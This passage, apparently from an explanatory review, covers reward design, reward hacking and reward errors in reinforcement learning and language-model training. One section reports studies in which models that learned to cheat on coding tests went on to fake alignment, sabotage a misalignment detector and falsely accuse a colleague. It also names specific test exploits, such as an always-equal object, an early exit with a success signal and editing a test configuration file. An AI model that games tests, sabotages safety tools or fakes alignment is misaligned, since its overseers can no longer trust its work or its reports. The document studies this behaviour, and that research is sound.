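The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty. It was capable of honesty, but whether it acted honestly depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

These results don't meet Turner's conditions, since the model wasn't interfering with its reward. The team's definition of reward-seeking also includes a model that wants approval only as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that would be hard to tell apart from reward-seeking, such as wanting training to reinforce each action or wanting the developer to deploy the model. Still, a model that only repeated habits from past rewards probably wouldn't change its behaviour so much after reading something new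 about the grader. Turner may be right about how reward shapes a system, and reward can also train a system to pay attention to reward.

### What exploits teach beyond the task

A model that learns to cheat on one test could learn only that trick, a general tendency to cheat, or something worse. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used the new exploits more often whether or not they were asked to cheat, but Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when asked. Training on exploits also makes models pay more attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences shifted one element of its coding style. The shift was 33 percentage points in the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B and 86 in a version that had learned to exploit its tests. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese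 model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the effects could go far beyond cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents. One trick was an object that evaluates as equal to any expected answer. Another ended the program with a success signal before the tests ran, and a third used a configuration file to alter the test results. The researchers then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. After it had learned to cheat, they ran six evaluations of other misbehaviour.

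According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Nobody had trained it to do any of this. Further training with human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

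Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, so training it to cheat also strengthened the rest of that character. If so, the model learns more than the false part of the target, since no test rewarded sabotage.

Attempts to reproduce the result in 2026 have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, used open models and the same exploits in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models learned to cheat in most set-ups, but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In one evaluation, the model works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by falsely accusing a human colleague of a violation. One small Olmo model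 framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials, but its average rate of misconduct across all the evaluations was 12.8 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B showed little increase in misconduct when it learned about the exploits from its prompt.

In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 discovered exploits for themselves in a more varied set of coding tasks. Both cheated frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But the researchers found almost no misconduct in evaluations that offered no obvious reward. They suspect that the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a bad character. The synthetic documents in the earlier studies may have encouraged models to see cheating as a single trait.

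Jose and Stastny did reproduce the effect in Llama-3.3-70B trained on their faulty tests. Misconduct rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Training on exploitable targets therefore risks causing broad misconduct, but doesn't always cause it.

### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues also varied what they told the model about cheating during training. The Decoder reports that strict warnings led to far more misalignment, while permission to cheat greatly reduced it. Cheating earned the reward in both cases. Asking for or allowing unwanted behaviour during training, then leaving out that instruction when people use the model, is called *inoculation prompting*. Anthropic says it already uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for exploits it fails to detect.

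The difference makes sense if training strengthens whatever leads to the reward. A model that cheats after a warning is practising disobedience as well as cheating, whereas one that cheats with permission is following instructions. The prompt that gives permission also matches the request to the reward, since the designer now asks the model to pass the tests and rewards it for doing so.

Jose and Stastny confirmed the main result. Their prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. The British team, Golechha and colleagues, got less clear results. Models with inoculation prompts had the highest misalignment rates on two of the evaluations, but the team agreed in the discussion of its post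 that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this. Jose had found earlier that a short permission isn't always enough, because complex behaviour needs a prompt that describes it specifically. Anthropic researchers found that more passes through the training data sometimes weaken the effect of the prompt.

Models trained with an inoculating prompt can still exploit the loophole. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models did so nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the inoculating sentence, and almost never once the researchers removed it. This is good as long as nothing else triggers the behaviour. But Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, re-ran seven earlier set-ups and argued that some of the apparent benefit may come from models tying the behaviour to the training prompt, which means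 they learn when to cheat rather than that cheating is harmless.

In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Inoculated models similarly passed the usual evaluations, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could trigger misconduct, even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually involves both, so these experiments may overstate the danger for models such as Claude.

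One way to avoid depending on a prompt would be to teach the model beforehand that the exploit is acceptable. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this, as it spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended its view in debate and approved of its own cheating. It still became misaligned when it learned to cheat, and more so than models that had read no such documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

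When documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This is a problem for the idea that a pretrained model can interpret the proxy, because a model's description of a proxy may not predict what it will learn from it.

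*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels feedback with a description of how the model's work is being evaluated. Inoculation prompting tries to keep the faulty part of a reward from affecting the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas these labels are meant to help the model learn how its behaviour should change as evaluation improves. Developers could then ask for the behaviour that suits a stricter evaluation than was practical in training. So far the method has been tested only in two small proof-of-concept experiments.

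## False rewards that help a limited learner

Designers would rather remove the loopholes in coding tests, but they put some other falsehoods into rewards on purpose. For example, they may reward steps towards a goal to speed up learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of every circle earned a reward and the rest brought no penalty.

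### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without rewarding circles. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns the true reward plus an extra term:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a matching charge.

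Klassen's (2016) lecture on their paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a corridor of four squares and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), so an agent that goes straight from the first square to the goal earns 97 in total.

Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step forward between squares, much like the bicycle's first reward. The agent then gains 2 for a step forward and still loses 1 for a step back, so it gains 1 every time it goes back and forth. If the designer instead gives the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, the agent still gains 2 for a step forward between squares but loses 4 for a step back. It now loses 2 every time it goes back and forth, as it does under the true reward.

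| Route | True reward | With 3 extra per step forward | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Back and forth once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Back and forth 20 times, then to the goal | 57 | 126 | 66 |

With potentials, every route earns exactly 9 more than its true total, so the best route stays the best. The same happens with any choice of potentials, because the extra terms cancel along the way. For a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

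[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and each later pair cancels in the same way. After T steps, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a discounted task that never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect this number, because it depends only on where the agent starts. In a discounted task that does end, the designer can get the same result by giving the final state a potential of zero.

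The γ in F is easy to overlook but necessary. With γ at 0.9, moving from potential 0 to potential 3 gives a reward of 2.7. Moving back one step later gives −3, which is discounted to −2.7, so the round trip adds up to zero. If the designer leaves out the γ, the round trip gives a net reward of 0.3 and the agent has a reason to circle again.

Potential-based rewards are therefore false about single steps but accurate about whole paths. They reward the agent for arriving at a promising state but not for staying there. By contrast, the proxy in the stepping-stone example from Marklund and colleagues rewarded a means as if it were an end, so the agent could receive a reward of 5 at every step by standing still.

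The most helpful potential for a state is its true value, the best return the agent can get from there. In the corridor these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 for the goal. Every step forward then earns 0 and every step back earns −2, so an agent can recognise a mistake without looking ahead. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but an estimate can be enough. For a grid on which moves succeed about 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps to the goal as the distance divided by 0.8, and also tried half that figure.

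Leaving the best policy unchanged also limits how much shaping can help. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that such shaping doesn't change the average update in policy gradient methods. From any state, the extra terms add up to the same number whichever action the agent takes, so they don't affect how the actions compare. Shaping can also make individual updates noisier. In Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, shaping has the same effect as starting from different estimates. That can save a lot of time, but with enough experience the agent would eventually have reached the same estimates without it.

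### The designer's reward and the agent's reward

Some agents could never find or carry out the best policy, however long they trained. For these agents, a reward that changes the best policy may work better than one that preserves it. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied this possibility by separating two jobs that a single reward normally does. The *designer's reward* scores the agent's behaviour, and the *agent's reward* guides it. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the agent's reward that leads to the highest score for the designer. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, writes the solution, in slightly simplified notation, as

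R* = arg max E[U(h)], over all candidate rewards R

where h is the history that results when an agent guided by R acts in its environment, U(h) is the total that the designer's reward gives to that history, and E is the average over chance events. In practice, the designer picks a candidate reward, runs an agent with it, scores the behaviour by the designer's reward and keeps the candidate that scores highest. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the winner can't do worse than it.

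Singh and colleagues first posed the problem for animals, with evolution as the designer and fitness as the true objective. Sorg gives the example of people who stay afraid of a snake after being told it is harmless. The fear is misplaced for that snake, but people aren't good at telling snakes apart, and they may not survive a mistake long enough to learn from it.

Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows how far the two rewards can differ. An agent on a 6-by-6 grid can eat worms in one corner, which the designer values at 0.04 each. It can also carry a worm around barriers to another corner and use it to catch and eat a fish, which is worth 1. The agent uses Q-learning and soon learns to eat worms, but it needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. Sorg searched separately for the best reward for agent lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

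For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly favoured eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences. These agents had time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to benefit from it. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function strongly favoured eating fish and heavily penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait.

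The reversed preferences improved only slightly on the true reward. The penalty for worms mattered much more. It made fishing worthwhile in lifetimes of 26,000 steps, compared with 40,000 under the true reward. In lifetimes longer than that, it gained agents about 450 extra fish. The comparison also gave the true reward an advantage, because Sorg tried adding various constants to it and used the version that worked best.

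### Foraging with limited foresight and sight

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested how the benefit of a false reward depends on the agent's limits. Their agent moves around a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

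The agent learns how its moves work and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it must look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. An agent that looks fewer steps ahead sometimes finds no reward, so all its actions look equally good and it picks one at random.

The candidate rewards combine the reward for worms with a bonus for novelty. The bonus for an action is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same state. Repeating an action after 2 steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after 100 steps earns 0.99. The designer doesn't care about novelty, but the bonus makes the agent search the corridors systematically instead of wandering.

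At a planning depth of 0, the reward made no difference because the agent didn't plan and moved at random. At intermediate depths the false reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. At depth 8 it no longer helped, since an agent with the true reward already behaved as well as possible.

In another experiment the agent could plan without a depth limit, but it saw the worm only when standing on the same square. It also had no memory of where it had just looked. Sorg and colleagues ran each version for 200,000 steps and averaged the results of 200 trials.

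| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sight, true reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Limited sight, best false reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The agent with the true reward did about 700 times worse than one acting at random. It tended to check the same place over and over, because its model of the world kept predicting that food might be there. The best false reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, which was enough to overcome those predictions. With it, the agent ate about 65 per cent as many worms as the unbounded agent, which kept track of where it had already looked.

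The novelty bonus helps both by changing the agent's goal and by acting as a crude memory, since it depends on the agent's history, which the agent's model leaves out. An agent with a proper memory and the true reward would have done better still, but it would have needed more computation.

False rewards can also steer an agent away from situations it doesn't understand. In one version of the task, the shortest route led through a dark room with two squares that the agent's sensor couldn't tell apart. With the true reward, the agent kept entering the room expecting to come out on the other side, but left on the side it had entered, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. The researchers then added a penalty for places where its predictions were poor and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best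 agent that avoids the room.

They repeated this test in a world where a giant fan blew the agent away from the food. The reward they had tuned for the dark room also worked well there. The agent earned 0.0782 per step with it, compared with 0.0335 with the true reward. This suggests that a false reward can suit a weakness of the agent rather than the details of one environment.

Sorg and colleagues built these small worlds to expose particular weaknesses, so the results show that false rewards can help a lot, but not how often they do. Their fifth experiment used a standard task designed by other researchers, in which an agent swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. The true reward subtracts 1 for every step the agent takes. Rewarding the height of the tip instead worked better at every level of detail they tried for the agent's estimates except the coarsest.

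### The cost of finding a good false reward

Those experiments didn't count the computing power used to search for a good reward. A designer might do better to use it on a more capable agent. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) counted this computing power by building agents with two parts. One part plans, while the other adjusts the planner's reward according to how well the planner's behaviour scores on the true reward.

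In a small foraging world, the two-part agent did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, planning further ahead using the true reward worked better, and a planner that looked 11 steps ahead behaved optimally.

The method also worked in the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on a full-sized board. The agents chose moves by simulating how the game might continue, and the adjustable reward gave a weight to each square a player could occupy. At the same search settings, the two-part agent needed up to nearly twice as much time per move. But given equal time, it beat a fixed opponent more often than an agent with the true reward did, because it needed fewer and shorter simulations to find good moves.

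### Planning for a shorter future

A reward can also be false about how much the future matters. A discount factor of 0.99 makes an agent plan over roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, while a factor of 0.6 shortens this to about 2.5 steps. Designers often use a lower factor than the true one to save computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that a lower factor can also improve the agent's decisions if the agent has learned about its environment from limited data.

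They explain this as a form of overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. An environment with 10 states and 2 actions in each has 1,024 possible policies. If the discount factor is 0 and the rewards are known, only one policy can be best, barring ties, which is to always take the action with the larger immediate reward. With a factor close to 1, at least 256 policies could be best, depending on where the actions lead. An agent that has to estimate where they lead from a few observations can easily choose a policy that looks good only by chance.

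Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from ignoring the distant future and falls to zero as the planning discount approaches the true one. The second comes from errors in the agent's model, and it grows with the planning discount and shrinks with more data. The best planning discount therefore usually lies between zero and the true one, and moves towards the true one as data accumulate.

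The limit is too loose to predict actual losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true discount is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.5, the limit's first term alone is 98, while the largest possible loss is 100. But the pattern it implies appeared in experiments. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions and estimated each one from 5 to 50 short runs. The true discount was always 0.99, but the best planning discount averaged less than 0.65 and rose as the agent got more data.

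They found the same pattern in an agent that knew the rules of its environment but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures. The best planning depth was always intermediate and increased with the number of simulations.

A designer can choose the shorter horizon by checking which discount works best on held-out data. In the experiments, this came close to the best fixed discount for every amount of data. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) also finds that shorter horizons may help, especially when the agent can't see everything relevant about its situation.

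### What happens when the limits are lifted

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that false rewards help less as designers reduce an agent's limitations. In the extreme case this is true by definition, because no other reward can raise the score of an agent that already behaves as well as possible by the designer's reward. In the foraging results, though, the benefit didn't fall steadily as the agent planned further ahead. It was zero for the agent that couldn't plan, rose at intermediate planning depths and disappeared at depth 8. Making a very weak learner more capable can therefore increase the value of a false reward at first.

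Even a very capable AI system isn't unlimited in this sense. Looking 8 steps ahead was enough only because the world had nine squares and a simple task. Sorg points out that the real world is too large for any agent to model or learn exactly. Agents can also be strong in one respect and weak in another. Most of the agents that Jiang and colleagues tested could plan perfectly and lacked only data, so more computing power wouldn't have removed the benefit of a shorter horizon. Today's language models have limits too, and Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors can help in training them with policy gradient.

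The conjecture implies that a false reward can become outdated. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps made the agent settle on eating worms. A longer-lived agent with the same reward would keep eating worms long after fishing became worthwhile. Similarly, a strong novelty bonus could lead an agent away from a worm it could see and plan to reach. A developer who reuses a reward that worked well for a weaker system should therefore check whether the new system still has the weakness the reward compensated for.

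Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged, however capable the learner becomes. But Sorg also shows that for some limited agents, even the best potential-based reward does worse than a reward that changes the best policy. A designer may therefore have to choose between a false reward that helps more now and a potential-based one that remains safe for a stronger learner.

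### Rewards that change with the learner

Adjusting a false reward during training can keep it from becoming outdated. Gupta and colleagues developed a two-level method for this, inspired by the optimal reward problem. At the lower level, an agent learns from a blend of the true reward and extra rewards that the designer thinks might help. At the upper level, the method adjusts the blend to improve the agent's score on the true reward alone. If an extra reward hurts that score, its weight can fall to zero. The method also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor, which tend to give useful feedback soon after each action. In tests ranging from small problems to complex control tasks, it performed well even when some of the extra rewards were harmful.

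Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapts rewards to what the learner can currently do. In one version, a teacher who knows the best policy watches the learner's policy change and revises the reward to suit it, so learners who start with different policies receive different rewards. In another, the agent has no teacher and designs its own extra rewards, including exploration bonuses.

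These methods still need a way to tell a good false reward from a bad one. Gupta's upper level uses the true reward, and Devidze's teacher already has the best policy. The methods are useful when a computer can measure success but the learner rarely achieves it, as in a large maze. They don't help with a goal that no computer can measure, such as a chatbot's honesty.

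## Reward errors that help or harm language-model training

Policy gradient can leave a language model stuck on answers that are fairly good but not the best, and a false reward can sometimes prevent this. Shang and colleagues proved this in a wider study of *reward errors*, cases in which the proxy and the true reward differ for the same output. They sort these errors by how they affect how fast the true reward rises during training, and find that some are harmless or even useful, although researchers usually treat them all as harmful.

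### Why training drifts towards mediocre outputs

Policy gradient changes an output's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so a common output that is slightly better than average can gain more than a rare one that is much better.

In one of the study's simulations, a model chooses among five outputs. The best has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the other three have −1. The model starts with a probability of 5 per cent on the best output, 50 per cent on the mediocre one and 15 per cent on each of the bad ones. The average reward is

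0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0

so each output's advantage equals its reward. In a step of size 1, the best output's score rises by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre output's by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, while each bad output's score falls by 0.15. The probabilities must still add up to 100 per cent, so the best output drops to 4.4 per cent even though its score rose.

If a proxy falsely gives the mediocre output −1 too, the average reward becomes −0.9. The best output then has an advantage of 1.9 and the other four each have an advantage of −0.1, so only the best output's score rises.

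| Steps | True reward: best / mediocre | Average true reward | False reward: best / mediocre | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% / 50.0% | 0.00 | 5.0% / 50.0% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 4.4% / 62.9% | 0.22 | 5.6% / 48.8% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.4% / 93.7% | 0.71 | 46.1% / 20.6% | 0.29 |
| 15 | 1.0% / 95.8% | 0.74 | 90.0% / 3.2% | 0.86 |

The run with the false reward does worse at first but overtakes the run with the true reward at step 13. A developer who compared the two after ten steps would have abandoned the false reward.

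The model trained on the true reward then stalls. Nearly all the probability is on the mediocre output, so the average reward is close to 0.8 and that output's advantage is close to zero. The best output still has an advantage of about 0.2, but it is so rare that its score barely moves. Its probability falls to about 0.02 per cent before recovering, and takes roughly 30,000 steps to reach 50 per cent, compared with 11 steps under the false reward.

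*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) had already described this attraction in a model with three actions, one of which started with a probability of 94 per cent. When the best action started at 5 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, training moved quickly to the best action. When those two figures were swapped, training first moved towards the wrong action.

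### How long the delay can be

Shang and colleagues prove that training on the true reward can take arbitrarily longer than training on a proxy that gives the mediocre output the lowest reward, provided the best output starts out rare enough. If the best output's starting probability is p, training takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the proxy.

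These exponents are close. If p becomes a thousand times smaller, the first bound grows by a factor of about 1,700 and the second by a factor of 1,000. The theorem therefore guarantees that the difference in training time grows as p shrinks, but that the ratio grows only slowly. In the five-output example, the actual ratio of training times is in the thousands.

The proof simplifies real training. It assumes a *linear softmax policy*, in which each output's score is a weighted sum of fixed numbers, called its features, and training changes only the weights. Training uses a single prompt, and each tiny update uses the exact average over all outputs instead of a sample. The features are also *orthonormal*, so changing one output's score has no direct effect on the others.

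The starting probabilities must also be lopsided. With a mediocre reward of 0.8, the bad outputs must together start with between 4 and 8 per cent of the probability, which leaves the mediocre output with more than 90 per cent. This last condition isn't essential, since training also stalls in simulations where the mediocre output starts at 50 per cent. The same stall occurs in simulations where the model learns from sampled outputs.

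The assumption about features matters more, because a neural network's outputs do affect one another. One version of the simulation gives the best output a feature vector of length 1.5 instead of 1. If that output has no features in common with the mediocre output, its score initially rises by 0.11 per unit of step size. If their features overlap strongly, the mediocre output's gains carry over and the best output's score rises by 0.54. If their features conflict, it falls by 0.31.

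A false low reward for a mediocre output can help when that output's features conflict with those of the best output, because a model that learns the mediocre output may never reach the best one. The false reward becomes harmful when the two outputs have very similar features, because learning the mediocre output then also teaches the best one, and the low reward can block the best output permanently. A nearly finished proof probably has a lot in common with a finished one, so marking it as worthless may be a mistake.

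The trap comes partly from the usual update rule, so a better algorithm could also remove the need for a false reward. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) adjust each term of the update according to its advantage and how improbable the output was. They prove that, in a limiting case of this method, the time to escape a mediocre output grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the better output. A neural network trained on handwritten digits also recovered from bad starting points faster with their method than with ordinary policy gradient.

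### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Suppose a model is learning to write a sorting program, and its programs currently earn an average reward of 0.4. The table gives an example of each error in Shang and colleagues' classification.

| Reward error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High reward for a bad output | A program that hardcodes the test answers earns more than a correct one | Harmful: the model can learn to exploit the proxy |
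| Middling reward for a bad output | A common program that runs but sorts nothing earns 0.6 | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| Wrong reward that is still below average | Gibberish earns 0.2 instead of 0 | Benign: its probability still falls |
| Wrong reward for a very improbable output | An exploit earns 1, but the model almost never writes it | Benign: it has almost no effect on the updates |
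| Low reward for a mediocre output | A program that fails only on empty lists earns 0 instead of 0.8, and the model writes it more often than a correct one | Beneficial: training goes straight to the correct program |

A developer who looked only for exploits would miss the second harmful error, because the bad program earns less reward than a correct one and the proxy therefore still ranks the correct program highest. The beneficial error, unlike potential-based shaping, changes how policies rank.

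The guarantee for improbable outputs weakens quickly as training goes on. For example, if features have length 1 and the reward is wrong by 1, keeping the trained model's probabilities within one percentage point of those the true reward would have produced requires the affected outputs to start with a probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below one in 24 billion for two. These are worst-case figures, but a rare exploit with a high reward does become more common during training, so an error that is benign in a short run can be harmful in a long one.

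### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every output correctly and still train a language model slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the rewards of a model's outputs and their mean. If a reward model scores three typical replies 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the order may be correct, but every advantage is tiny and the language model hardly changes. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

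Multiplying all the scores by 100 would raise the variance, but developers usually rescale rewards to a common range. The reward needs to separate the outputs that the language model is likely to produce. A reward model can give all of these nearly equal scores and give widely different scores only to outputs that the language model almost never writes.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a strong reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five proxies on its preferences and made a sixth by narrowing the range of the strong model's scores without changing their order.

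| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five learned proxies | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59 to 66% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the true reward. Across the five learned proxies and the squeezed reward, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because there were only six rewards and the researchers built one of them to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs,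 where the proxies' gains levelled off sooner and overoptimisation could occur.

Reward variance matters because of how policy gradient learns. If a developer instead has the model write many replies and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are. *MMR1* (2025) favours training prompts with high reward variance, and proves that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to that variance.

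Scoring a mediocre output falsely low helps for a different reason. In the five-output example, the true reward starts with a higher variance than the false one, 0.82 compared with 0.19. After ten steps, the variance of the true reward has fallen to 0.15 because the model produces little except the mediocre output, while the variance of the false reward has risen to 0.99. A developer who measured variance only at the start would have chosen the true reward, which trains the model less well in this example.

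### Partial credit or all or nothing

When a task has several requirements, developers must decide whether to reward a reply that meets only some of them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a language model to check each reply against a list of requirements and rewards the share met, so a reply that meets two of three earns 2/3. This lets the model being trained learn before it can meet all three, but it also rewards incomplete work.

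Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by adding two constraints to ordinary prompts. One pair of constraints required the reply to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied with one that gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

Partial credit can favour partly correct replies over fully correct ones. Suppose a model satisfies the first constraint half the time, the second 2 per cent of the time and both 1 per cent of the time. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.26. Replies that satisfy only the first constraint have a probability of 0.49 and an advantage of 0.24, while fully correct replies have a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 0.74. The scores of the partly correct replies therefore rise 16 times as fast. With the all-or-nothing reward, only the fully correct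 replies have a positive advantage.

In the experiments, when Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could teach it to satisfy only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it to satisfy both. When the model was about equally good at the two constraints, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, behaved similarly.

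However, the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half of the runs in the lopsided case. In the rest, the model learned neither constraint because it had produced too few fully correct replies to learn from. For some other pairs, partial credit taught both constraints quickly even though their starting rates were very different, while all-or-nothing training sometimes failed.

If the model never produces a fully correct output, an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming problems of this kind. Training on the share of tests passed improved the programs, but the gains soon levelled off. Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. At the switch, fewer than 1 per cent of programs did so. After a period of exploration, the model suddenly found the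 key strategy and its success rate rose quickly.

Developers can also change how they score partial success. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that counting passed tests misdirects training because some tests are much harder than others, so it gives each test its own weight. A program that passes nine trivial tests but fails the one hard test would then no longer earn 90 per cent of the reward.

### Random and systematic mistakes

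The errors considered so far attach to particular outputs. A checker can also make mistakes at random. Suppose it accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1. In general the gap is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

As long as J is positive, the checker's random mistakes weaken the training signal but don't change its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that the effect of training changes sharply at zero. When J is negative, the checker rewards wrong answers more than right ones on average, and training makes the model worse.

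Models can tolerate a good deal of this noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports training Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. The model's results stayed within about one percentage point of those from error-free training at error rates of up to 20 per cent, and within about two points at 30 per cent, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the losses could be larger.

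*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic mistake but not a random one. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in ten at random, no way of writing wrong answers is accepted more often than another. If all those mistakes occur on answers that end with a certain phrase, the model can learn to use that phrase. The two checkers have the same error rate at the start of training, so a developer can't use that rate to tell which one is safe.

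### The same reward for different models

Developers usually choose reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the better output gets the higher score. This measure treats all wrong rankings alike. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware* version that ignores a wrong ranking if every worse output still scores below the language model's current average. For example, if that average is 0.4 and a reward model scores a good reply 0.1 and a bad one 0.3, ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't because training will still make the bad reply less likely.

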